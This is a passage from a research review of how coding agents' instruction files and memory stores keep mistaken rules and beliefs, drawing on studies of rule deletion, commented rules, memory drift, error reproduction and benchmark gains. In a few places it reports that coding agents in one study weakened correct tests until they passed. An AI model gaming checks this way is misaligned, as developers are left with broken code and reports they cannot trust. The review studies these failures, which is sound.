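Age is the number of commits to the file since someone added the rule, *s* sets the starting chance, and *b* sets how fast it falls. The fitted values are 0.072 for *s* and 0.222 for *b*, so the chance halves about every three commits. It is 5.8% at age 1, 4.6% at age 2 and 0.8% at age 10.

The share of rules that survive is the product of the chances of not being deleted at each age, 0.942 × 0.954 × 0.963 and so on. The later factors are so close to 1 that the product levels off at about 0.745, which means about 74.5% of rules are never deleted individually.

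If each commit adds *A* rules, the file has roughly *A* × 0.745 × *t* rules after *t* commits. With six additions per commit, 100 commits leave 6 × 0.745 × 100 = 447 rules, plus about seven recent ones that someone will later delete. The number of rules keeps rising linearly as long as people keep editing the file.

By contrast, if a file's maintainers never forgot, every rule would keep a 7.2% chance of deletion at each commit. The file would level off at about 83 rules, because 7.2% of 83 is six and deletions would then match additions.

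Nine in ten real files ended with 131 rules or fewer. The formula predicts more partly because it leaves out wholesale rewrites. It is more useful for describing the periods between rewrites, when a mistaken rule that has lasted ten commits is very unlikely to be removed in the next one.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The chance of deletion could fall with age for reasons other than forgetting, so Chakrabarti compared four alternatives with the data.

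| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rules go out of date | Maintainers delete old rules more often | They delete old rules less often |
| The file moves on to new topics | Maintainers delete old rules more often, whoever wrote them | They delete old rules less often, and authors delete their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people do |
| Bad rules go early and good ones stay | The chance of deletion falls along a different curve | That curve fits worse |
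| Maintainers have limited time | The number of deletions stays the same as the file grows | Doubling the file raises deletions by about two thirds |

Mehtiyev and colleagues' examples show that a rule can go out of date without anyone deleting it, so the finding on outdated rules doesn't mean that rules stay current.

Limited time probably explains part of the pattern, since deletions rise more slowly than the number of rules. But when Chakrabarti compared files of similar size, older rules were still less likely to be deleted.

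The idea that maintainers remove bad rules early is harder to dismiss. In the main analysis, the forgetting curve scored 0.815 on a measure where 1 is a perfect fit, while the early-removal curve scored −0.482, worse than a flat average. The scores were much closer, at 0.658 and 0.543, with a second way of combining the repositories. The difference matters for distorted lessons because a rule's age is some evidence that it is sound if bad rules go early, but an old rule may be no better than a new one if people simply forget. Under either fitted curve, a file without rewrites would keep growing, though more and more slowly under early removal.

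Authors may delete more of their own rules because they know the reasons for them, or because they feel freer to change their own work. Nobody measured what the maintainers remembered. Only 0.9% of the instructions give a reason with a phrase such as "because". Files that had ever included such a phrase were rewritten a third less often, but this may be because careful teams both explain their rules and keep their files tidy.

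### Written rules in human organizations

Organizations had this problem long before coding agents did. *The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) uses the history of Stanford University's written rules to develop a theory of how such rules change. In its account, a problem or outside pressure draws attention to a rule, the organization writes, revises or drops it, and attention then moves elsewhere. Written rules last longer than unwritten ones, so a rule can remain in force after people have lost interest in the events that prompted it.

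Earlier studies found that in some settings, the longer a rule goes unchanged, the less likely the organization is to revise it but the more likely it is to suspend it altogether. *Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) reproduced this pattern in a simulation where organizations tolerated outdated rules until the rules were beyond repair. Instruction files change in a similar way, with few small deletions and then a rewrite of the whole file. The parallel isn't exact, because a suspension removes one rule and a rewrite removes dozens.

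Schulz (1998) found that a large American research university added rules more slowly as they accumulated, perhaps because the existing rules already covered more of the situations that came up. Chakrabarti found no such slowdown in instruction files, and longer files even gained slightly more rules per commit. This may be because agents don't always follow the rules they have, so a developer may respond to a repeated mistake by adding another rule about it.

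### Comments that record reasons

Programmers often explain puzzling code to later readers in comments, which the computer ignores. Chakrabarti tested the same idea for instruction files, using writing tasks from the IFEval benchmark. Each task has requirements that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs.

Chakrabarti hid the original instructions and had a model, the maintainer, work them out from failures. In each round, another model did a task using the current list of rules, and a program checked two of the hidden requirements. The maintainer saw only a vague complaint about each failure, for example that the word count was off. It could add or delete rules but not reword them. Each round had a new maintainer, which could learn about earlier rounds only from the rules and any comments on them. The model doing the task never saw the comments.

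Comments kept the lists short but did not make them more correct. After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, lists with comments averaged 2.2 rules and were 1.4% larger than the original instructions, while lists without comments averaged 6.6 rules and were 211.3% larger. Both kinds of list met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, compared with 85.6% for the original instructions, which also averaged 2.2 rules.

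To test what caused the effect, Chakrabarti did a set of shorter runs, with 15 rounds on 64 tasks, and measured size relative to the smallest set of instructions that still worked.

| Comments | Excess size |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Maintainers wrote them but never saw them again | 35.9% |
| Maintainers read comments from unrelated tasks | −0.2% |
| Maintainers read the comments for their own task | 12.7% |

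Nearly half of the reduction came from writing a reason that no later maintainer read. Unrelated comments shortened the lists even more, but the share of requirements those lists met was 5.1 percentage points lower than with relevant comments, so the maintainers had probably deleted rules they needed.

The format of the comments also mattered. Each comment had to state a guess about the requirement, the evidence for that guess, the failure that prompted it, what would disprove it, and which guesses had already failed. When maintainers wrote free-form notes instead, almost all of the benefit disappeared. Adding an informal reason to each rule may therefore help little.

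The figure of 1.4% also comes from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When Claude Opus 5 maintained the lists, those without comments were 572% too large after 15 rounds. Comments reduced the excess by 351 percentage points, but the lists were still more than three times the size of the originals.

### A small test on real instruction files

Chakrabarti also tried comments on 11 real instruction files that their maintainers had later rewritten. The files didn't record the reasons for their rules, so a model reconstructed a comment for each rule from the project's history before the rewrite. Another model shortened each file once with the comments and once without them. Claude Haiku 4.5 then attempted 37 real tasks with each version, and two other models judged how well it followed the rules that the maintainers had kept.

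| Version of the file | Average number of rules | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Shortened without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Shortened with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti reports a relative improvement of 17.7%, from 37.5% to 44.2%. The gain over leaving the original file alone is only 2.1 percentage points. The test also did not measure whether the code worked, and the judges often disagreed about whether a rule applied to a task. Still, the result suggests that a model with some account of why rules exist can delete more of them with less damage.

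### When the recorded reason is a guess

In the IFEval experiment, maintainers knew which complaint had led to a rule but had to guess the requirement behind it. For a haiku task, the complaint was only that "a certain letter" did not appear the right number of times. By round 14, the maintainer had settled on exactly eight uses of the letter *e*. Its comment listed 6, 7, 10 and 15 as counts that had already failed, and noted that a haiku with eight had just failed too. The comments stopped later maintainers from repeating the same numbers but passed on the guess that the letter was *e*.

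A coding agent can do the same with a real failure. The agent that wrongly blamed a new PDF library for the clashing invoice tests might leave this comment:

> Stay on the old PDF library. Reason: the new version breaks the invoice tests.

This could make the rule harder to remove, because the misattributed cause now looks like an established fact. Nakayashiki's experiment gives some grounds for concern, since two models that resisted bare orders still followed lessons that came with a reason. A more useful comment would separate what happened from the explanation:

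> Stay on the old PDF library. The tests failed once with the new version and passed once with the old one. My guess is that the new version is at fault. That guess is wrong if the tests also fail with the old version.

An agent that reads this comment has a reason to doubt the rule the next time the tests fail. Chakrabarti's format includes a similar line about what would prove a guess wrong, but the line's value is unproven because removing any single part of the format made no statistically clear difference. An earlier format labeled observations and guesses separately, and its maintainers became reluctant to add rules. They met only 33% of the requirements and left 14% of the lists empty, though that format also differed from the final one in other ways.

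Developers can already try this in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the program removes HTML comments on their own lines in CLAUDE.md before loading the file, but an agent that opens the file directly can still read them. Claude Code also has a command that checks instruction files for contradictions and references to files that no longer exist. That could catch the outdated test command, but not the PDF rule, which names a real library and contradicts nothing. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety rules from automatic pruning, because an agent working from comments will sometimes delete a rule whose reason was sound.

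## False beliefs that stay in memory or return after deletion

The slow growth of instruction files shows how long a wrong rule can last, but not how much harm it does. One way to measure that harm is to erase a single false belief from an agent's notes and see whether the agent does better. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is this machine playing?* with a belief that an agent had formed on its own. Even after a belief is erased, the runs it influenced can lead an agent to write the same rule again.

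### An agent that threw its towers together

Cloos and colleagues put thirteen agents on simulated islands, each with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, with a virtual body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The agents had no task. Every hour for thirty hours, the researchers reset the session and the island but kept each agent's text files, which included a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. The agents steadily added to these files and rarely deleted anything.

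The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared their results with those of thirteen new agents that had blank memory files. The notes helped on most tasks. For example, experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for new ones. But the two groups did about equally well at building the tallest tower, and two of the experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any new agent.

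Agent 7, among the weakest tower builders, had falsely written in its memory that the Place command couldn't stack blocks reliably and that the agent should throw them onto the tower instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief from both memory files, then ran the original and edited versions of the agent five times each. The edited version built significantly taller towers.

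The two versions differ only in the erased text, so the comparison is good evidence that the belief caused the poor results. Rerunning the original version also makes it unlikely that Agent 7's first poor result was chance. But all ten runs start from one agent's memory, and Cloos and colleagues picked an agent that was already doing badly, so the result doesn't show how often such beliefs arise.

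A new agent's transcript suggests how this kind of belief can start. The agent failed to place a block at a height of 0.375 and succeeded at 1.0. It worked out that stacking requires a precise height only after its next block landed beside the tower instead of on top. An agent that stopped after the first few attempts could easily have blamed the command.

Such a belief also tends to persist, because an agent that has given up on placing blocks won't see placement succeed. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that the rock couldn't be placed, and it learned that it could only because it tried again at a greater height.

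Even a true note can make an agent do worse at some tasks. Agent 1 had discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it mid-jump. When the researchers erased this technique, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point. But in the task that allowed climbing, it got more objects up there, probably because it went back to carrying and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

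### One lesson before 24 failures

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unsupported lesson that affected several tasks. Hippo is a memory system that compares several attempts at the same task before it writes a lesson. In the example, an agent working in WebArena's copy of GitLab had to list the repositories with more than 100 stars that the user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A".

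In an early version of Hippo, the model that wrote the lessons could see the benchmark's correct answers. It saved the advice to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" to all of them, although the correct answers named repositories. It failed all 24 attempts, eight at each task.

The advice is correct as written, but it doesn't give a way to find out whether any repository passes the threshold. The model didn't have to find this out in any run before it wrote the lesson, because it already had the answer.

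A later version of Hippo produced a more useful lesson: open the user's own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at the same three tasks, and at a fourth.

The first lesson may have caused the failures, but this comparison can't prove it because Song and colleagues changed two things between the versions. They hid the correct answers from the model that wrote the lessons, and they stopped treating lucky successes as good examples. They acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. The new lesson also supplied a working method, so its success doesn't show how the agent would have done with no lesson. A cleaner test would delete only the "N/A" lesson and repeat the same tasks, as Cloos and colleagues did with the tower belief.

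### Mistakes that agents copy from their own records

A false belief can also spread without anyone stating it as a rule. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store complete past tasks and outputs. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on a network. For each new task, an agent retrieves the most similar past tasks and uses them as examples.

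Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. This helps if the old output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake. If the agent then saves its new output, later runs can repeat the mistake too. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

They compared four policies for what to save, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The table shows each agent's success rate.

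| What the agent saved | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents performed worse when they saved every run than when they saved nothing, and the difference was clear for two of them. To measure how much of this came from errors in memory, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own past paths with the correct ones. The agent drove better with the corrected examples from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent saved every run or let a model approve which runs to save, as you would expect if saved errors led to new errors that were saved in turn. With the strict check, the gap gradually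 closed.

In another test, Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the paths in the driving agent's 180 starting records. The errors were large enough that many of those records would probably have counted as failures. Over the first 500 test cases, performance dropped rapidly even though the agent saved nothing new. This test therefore shows the harm from copying bad examples, while the widening gap is the evidence that saved copies increase that harm.

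Deleting bad records helped only when the agent had a reliable way to recognise them. Xiong and colleagues removed a record if the agent had used it at least five times with poor average results. This raised the network agent's success rate from 63.3% to 67.7% when they checked results against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model judged the results, probably because the model's low ratings also led to useful records being deleted.

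### Memory drift without an attacker

Notes can gradually become inaccurate even if nobody tampers with them. This is known as memory drift. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) list three ways an agent's memory can become false: the agent mistakes a coincidence for a general pattern, it moves to an environment where its experience no longer applies, or new information contradicts what it remembers. They found that an agent's answers often don't reveal the problem. Their detector instead uses the model's internal activity, which users of commercial coding agents usually can't see.

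Song and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol work through 450 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with several memory systems. At intervals, they tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks it had never seen. ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory helped at first, but the model eventually performed worse with either one than without memory on both sets of tasks.

Hippo, which deletes an old entry when a new one replaces it, held 83 entries after 400 tasks, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, while the better of the other two systems solved 62% and 60%. A version of Hippo that only added entries scored 14 to 16 percentage points lower than the full system.

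Song and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. Flawed lessons may have misled the agent each time it retrieved them, or new entries may have crowded out useful old ones. In the second case, performance would fall even if every note were accurate, so the decline alone doesn't prove that the notes had become false.

Frequent rewriting of lessons can also hurt performance. On WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.2% of tasks without memory, 70.1% when Hippo only added lessons, and 72.9% when it also deleted them. It solved 54.6% when a model could rewrite and merge the existing lessons at each update. Constant rewriting also did worst in the earlier experiment with visual puzzles.

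### How a deleted rule comes back

After a team deletes a false rule, the agent may still have records of runs in which it followed that rule. If it later draws lessons from those records, it can write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Unlike in error propagation, the mistake returns as a newly written lesson, not just as a copied action.

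The online shop whose agent wrongly blamed the new PDF library could run into this problem. For the next twenty sessions, the agent follows its note and installs the old version before running the tests, which usually pass. A developer then deletes the note. When the agent next reviews its successful runs, it sees that nearly all of them began by installing the old library, so it writes a new rule that appears to have twenty successes behind it: "Install the old PDF library first. This works reliably."

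Wang and colleagues break down the chance of this happening into three parts:

chance that a bad lesson descends from an earlier one and enters memory = *q* × *α* × *η*

Here *q* is the chance that the records behind a new lesson include a run made with a bad lesson loaded, *α* is the chance that the new lesson is then also bad, and *η* is the chance that the system saves that bad lesson. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the agent has an 18% chance of saving a bad lesson this way each time it writes a lesson (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18). Deleting the original rule doesn't bring *q* to zero, because the old runs are still in the records. A system could bring *q* to zero by setting aside every run made under the rule, or bring *η* to zero by rejecting every bad lesson. The formula is not evidence that this process happens in practice.

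Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of stored lessons. They counted one lesson as a parent of another if it had been in the agent's context during a run that the second lesson drew on. They flagged a lesson as bad if the agent had retrieved it at least three times and had a success rate at least 5 percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't.

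In most of the six settings examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world.

This is an association, and differences in task difficulty could also explain it. Agents will often fail on hard kinds of tasks whatever their notes contain, so both earlier and later lessons about those tasks would look bad even if they were accurate. Having a parent lesson in the context also doesn't prove that the agent followed it. Wang and colleagues did not control for task difficulty, and they had neither the number of lessons in each group nor a sound estimate of the uncertainty. They conclude only that the pattern is consistent with error reproduction.

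A direct test would plant a false rule, let the agent work under it, delete it, and count how often the rule returned compared with runs that never had it. Wang and colleagues' closest experiment gave an agent deliberately wrong lessons but didn't delete them or track what the agent learned while using them. On 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 40% of the time with useful lessons, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones. It therefore completed about one fewer task with wrong lessons than with none.

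### Keeping the runs and discarding the lessons

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores what happened but not what the agent concluded from it. The system keeps each trajectory and its outcome. When a new task arrives, it finds similar past runs and uses them in one of four ways:

- give the agent the records as they are;
- extract patterns of action from successful runs;
- write a broader plan from successful runs;
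- write warnings from failed runs, with a successful one for contrast.

The agent uses the resulting guidance for one task. The system then discards it and writes new guidance tailored to the next task.

To choose among the four, the system looks at how each did on similar tasks. It takes the average past reward, with a small deduction for the extra work of writing guidance, and adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried:

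score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of similar past attempts the system considers, and *n* is the number that used that option. Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which the task is to heat an egg and put it on a table. Two of ten similar attempts used warnings, with an average reward of 0.65. The bonus is 0.54, so warnings score 1.19. Raw records score 0.64, and the other two options also score lower than warnings. The system then reads three failures and writes, among other things, that the agent must not heat an object it isn't holding.

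Wang and colleagues tested the design on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each model went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks before a final test on new tasks. The table shows success averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Stored lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
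| Stored trajectories | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% |
| Both | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Anti-Persistence | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% |

Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The two exceptions were with Gemma on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. On ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes reflections on its attempts, scored 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. On ScienceWorld, storing both trajectories and lessons scored 56.3%, compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. Gemma's average score was only 0.6 points higher with Anti-Persistence than with storing both, so the design may matter less for some models.

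A narrower comparison changed only whether the system discarded its lessons or saved them for reuse. Saving them lowered Llama's success on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its score with no memory. Qwen's success fell 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop. This comparison gives stronger evidence of harm from stored lessons than the ancestry analysis does. It doesn't show that deleted errors come back, because the agent could also retrieve and follow the saved lessons directly.

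Filtering lessons didn't remove the harm of storing them in the one case where Wang and colleagues tried it. They gave Anti-Persistence a permanent store of new lessons that GPT-5.5 had checked and approved, and Qwen's success rate on WebShop fell from 56% to 44%. Discarding every lesson also has a drawback, because the agent has to work out reliable knowledge again each time, though Anti-Persistence averaged no more model calls per task than the alternatives.

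By default, Claude Code keeps its notes and deletes most old transcripts, which is almost the reverse of Anti-Persistence. A team that wanted to try Anti-Persistence would first have to keep its transcripts for longer. The team would also be going beyond the evidence, because the benchmarks involve short text-based tasks rather than months of work on one code base.

Anti-Persistence can also let errors return. Its temporary guidance shapes the agent's run, and the system stores a record of that run and draws on it for later guidance. If the guidance for one task wrongly advises the agent to install an old library, the system discards the advice but keeps a record of the installation. The ancestry analysis would miss this because it counts only stored lessons.

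Memory can also preserve mistakes when a failed run is recorded as a success. Xiong and colleagues' agents kept complete records and still copied their own mistakes, especially when nobody checked what went into memory. Anti-Persistence can separate good runs from bad because the benchmark reports whether each one succeeded. A coding agent often has only the project's tests to judge by. If it weakens a correct test until it passes, as many did in Liang and colleagues' experiments, the run would be stored as a success for later sessions to imitate. Someone who discovered the mistake could remove the affected runs only if the system had recorded which guidance each run used.

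## Whether memory and instruction files help coding agents on balance

Memory probably helps coding agents a little on average, but the gain is often too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the experiments that found lessons doing harm used tasks on which a lesson was likely to mislead, so they can't show whether a team would do better without memory. That depends on how many ordinary tasks an agent completes only because of its memory, and how many it fails because of it.

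### Adding a rule after each mistake

Many practitioners write a rule whenever an agent gets something wrong. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in a January 2026 thread, quoted in *Field Notes* (2026), "Anytime we see Claude do something incorrectly we add it to the CLAUDE.md." According to InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026), sharing lessons is one of several practices Cherny uses to make productivity compound over time. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* goes further and advises developers to engineer a solution after any mistake so that the agent never repeats it. The solution could be a note, a hook or a better tool.

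The argument for instruction files is strong. A correction made in conversation is gone by the next session, and each colleague may have to make it again. One line in a shared file takes a minute to write and can prevent all those repeats. Anthropic advises waiting for a second mistake before adding a line, and suggests checking the file every quarter for lines to delete.

Memory can also help a lot when new tasks resemble old ones. *MUSE* (2026) tested a memory system on 140 scientific coding tasks. The agent got 44.3% of them right without memory and 62.1% with memory from a different set of tasks in the same field.

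### GitHub's test with working developers

The best evidence from everyday use comes from an A/B test, which compares similar groups of users with and without a feature. GitHub reports in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* that developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) with memory and 83% without. Feedback on comments from Copilot's code reviewer was 77% positive with memory and 75% without.

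GitHub gives a p-value below 0.00001 for both results, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't publish the number of pull requests, but a seven-point difference would need roughly 900 in each group to reach that p-value. If GitHub assigned the groups at random, memory probably caused the increase.

But a merge shows only that a developer accepted the code. If a lesson leads an agent to weaken a correct test, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, the project's checks will pass and a merge may become more likely. The seven-point gain is also a net figure. For every hundred pull requests, memory might have led to eight extra merges and prevented one, or led to 15 and prevented eight. The result may not apply to ordinary notes, because Copilot's agents are told to check each memory against the code it cites. GitHub's examples of memories are also facts about a project, such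 as three files that must share a version number, rather than diagnoses of failures.

### Tasks rescued and tasks harmed

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted gains and losses separately. The researchers took 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found 2,987 earlier changes to the same projects, nearly nine per task on average. An agent worked through the earlier changes in date order while a memory system stored what it learned. The researchers then froze the memory and had the agent attempt the main task three times.

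The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek V4 Flash, with Claude Code's own memory switched off. With unrestricted web access and no memory of any kind, it solved 93% of the tasks, often by finding the published fix. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore blocked the sources of those fixes, which lowered the rate to 73%.

To save money, they ran the memory comparison on 183 of the 344 tasks. These were all 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three preliminary runs, and 50 of the 211 that it had usually solved. They tested five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS, Supermemory and Claude-Mem) with three kinds of history:

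- relevant history, with 3–10 related changes;
- noisy history, which adds unrelated changes for a total of 7–21;
- repository history, with 13–35 changes from longer-term development.

They paired each of the three memory runs with each of three new runs without memory. A pair counts as a rescue if only the run with memory succeeded, and as harm if only the run without it did. The table shows the averages for the five systems.

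| History | Harder tasks: rescue | Harder tasks: harm | Easier tasks: rescue | Easier tasks: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 11.7% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Noisy | 11.5% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Repository | 11.7% | 7.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

The change in the success rate equals rescue minus harm. On the harder tasks, memory raised the success rate from 35.3% to about 39–40%. On the easier tasks, the agent succeeded 94.0% of the time without memory. Memory made little difference there, and slightly lowered the rate with the two longer histories. If the 50 easier tasks are typical of all 211 easier tasks, the average gain over all 344 tasks would be only about 1 to 2 percentage points.

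An average can hide both effects when they cancel out. With MemOS and repository history, the agent solved 35.3% of the harder tasks, the same share as without memory, but the rescue and harm rates were both 9.9%.

### How much of the harm is chance

Some of these changes would happen without any memory. Suppose an agent solves a task in two-thirds of its runs, with or without memory. Pairing runs that use memory with runs that don't would then give a rescue rate of 22% and a harm rate of 22%, even though memory had no effect.

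Chen, Liu and colleagues don't report what the rescue and harm rates would be if memory had no effect, but their other results allow an estimate. Their counts imply that 30 to 36 of the 133 harder tasks had mixed results in the three new runs without memory. Two of the three runs of such a task, picked at random, differ two thirds of the time, split evenly between rescues and harms. Comparing two sets of runs without memory would therefore give rescue and harm rates of about 7.5–9% each.

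The measured harm rate of 7–8% is no higher than this, but the rescue rate of nearly 12% is higher. So memory probably helped, and the harm rate alone is not evidence that it also hurt. The harm rate doesn't show that memory was harmless either, because real improvements on the tasks with mixed results would lower it and could mask some damage.

The effect of unrelated history is also uncertain. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that it tends to increase harm, and harm was higher with noisy history than with relevant history. On the harder tasks, however, harm fell back to 7.0% with repository history, the longest of the three.

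They also ran 29 other memory systems once each on 150 of the tasks, with relevant history. The agent solved 47.8% without memory and an average of 49.5% with it. The best system reached 52.7%, but the highest score from 29 single runs is usually partly due to luck.

### Four ways that memory caused failures

Better evidence of harm comes from reading the failed runs. Chen, Liu and colleagues looked at the 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three new runs without memory. They blamed memory for a failure only if it had visibly shaped the decision or edit that failed. They found 115 such cases and four overlapping patterns:

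- **Compatibility mismatch:** the agent relied on a memory whose assumptions didn't hold for the current task.
- **Misapplied transfer:** the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage.
- **Scope expansion:** the agent extended an old solution beyond what the task needed.
- **Failure to revise:** the agent kept following its memory when the evidence contradicted it.

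Misapplied transfer was the most common pattern with every kind of history, and it often happened after the agent had found the right files. Compatibility mismatch was most frequent when all the history was relevant. Finding related memories isn't enough to prevent it, because old work on the same feature can rest on assumptions that no longer hold.

### Raw trajectories saved steps

Chen, Liu and colleagues also gave the agent the complete trajectories of its earlier runs instead of a memory system's notes. The agent needed about 34% fewer steps than with no memory, mainly because it searched and read fewer files. They suggest that a trajectory keeps the order of inspections, failed attempts and test results, which notes tend to leave out.

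The agent didn't solve more tasks with the trajectories. Its success rate on the harder tasks was 37–40%, about the same as with the memory systems. On the easier tasks with repository history it was 90.0%, four percentage points lower than with no memory. The trajectories also made the agent read 2.5 to 5 times as much text on the harder tasks, so taking fewer steps doesn't necessarily make it cheaper to run.

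### Instruction files and correctness

Instruction files have had even smaller effects in tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files.

| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Average change in success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
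| A model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
| A model | New tasks | −2 points | 0.37 |
| Developers | New tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but developer-written files did significantly better than model-written files. Model-written files raised the cost of a task by 20–23%, and developer-written files raised it by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. They used the Python tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code when they had a file. Most files included a project overview, but it didn't help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

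Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a similar result in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53.3% without the project's AGENTS.md and 55.6% with it, while Codex solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Khatri read several runs that had failed only a few tests and found that the agents had made design or implementation mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

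A file can still save time. One project's AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. The result comes from only five tasks and could be chance, but measuring only correctness would not reveal this kind of benefit.

The content of the rules may also matter less than their authors expect. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes an earlier study in which randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules that people had selected. In that study, only explicit prohibitions helped on their own.

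These results don't necessarily contradict GitHub's. A developer may reject working code because it ignores the project's conventions, while a benchmark counts it as a success if the tests pass. Notes about conventions could therefore raise the merge rate without raising a benchmark score. Most lines in instruction files are not lessons from failures, so neither study shows what effect those lessons have.

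### A correct summary and an unrelated one

In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) compared relevant and irrelevant memories by giving 99 bug-fixing tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each task had a known related task in a pool of earlier runs. The agent solved 23 tasks with no memory, 23 with a summary of the related task and 23 with an irrelevant summary, which the researchers call "wrong".

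The wrong summary described an unrelated task, so the agents had little reason to use it. They mentioned only 3.4% of the file and code names in it, compared with 45.7% of those in the correct summary. A summary that named the right files but gave a false cause for the problem would be harder to dismiss, so the result doesn't show that agents can safely ignore distorted lessons.

Each summary condition also had only one run. When Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues repeated the condition without memory, the agent solved 23, 26 and 25 tasks. If a correct summary helped the agent solve two or three more tasks, that gain could easily have gone unnoticed.

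The paper's own system, REM, stores a short document with sections on where the bug was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix. It shows the agent the original edits at most once, and only after a test fails. With REM, the agent solved 27, 29 and 26 tasks. In the 297 pairs of runs, there were 20 in which the agent succeeded only with REM and 12 in which it succeeded only without memory. The net gain of eight is not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but the average cost per task fell by 17%.

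Memory appeared to hurt stronger models. The two best of the five models did worse with every form of memory tested, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues suggest memory displaced reasoning that would have found the bug. But a model that solves more tasks unaided also has more successes to lose, and four of the five models had only one run per condition.

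### Why small studies find so little

The number of tasks limits what most of these studies can detect. Khatri calculated that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. With 17 tasks, a study would miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. Khatri's results therefore don't rule out a useful gain or a serious loss.

Harm is even harder to measure because memory can only cause an agent to fail a task that it would otherwise have solved. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), memories containing the answer to a task could have done harm in only 16 cases, and did so in 12.5% of them. Memories from random tasks did harm in 14.5% of the cases where they could have. With only 16 cases in the first group, the study could have detected a difference between the two rates only if the first had been at least 44%.

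### How common the harm is and where it comes from

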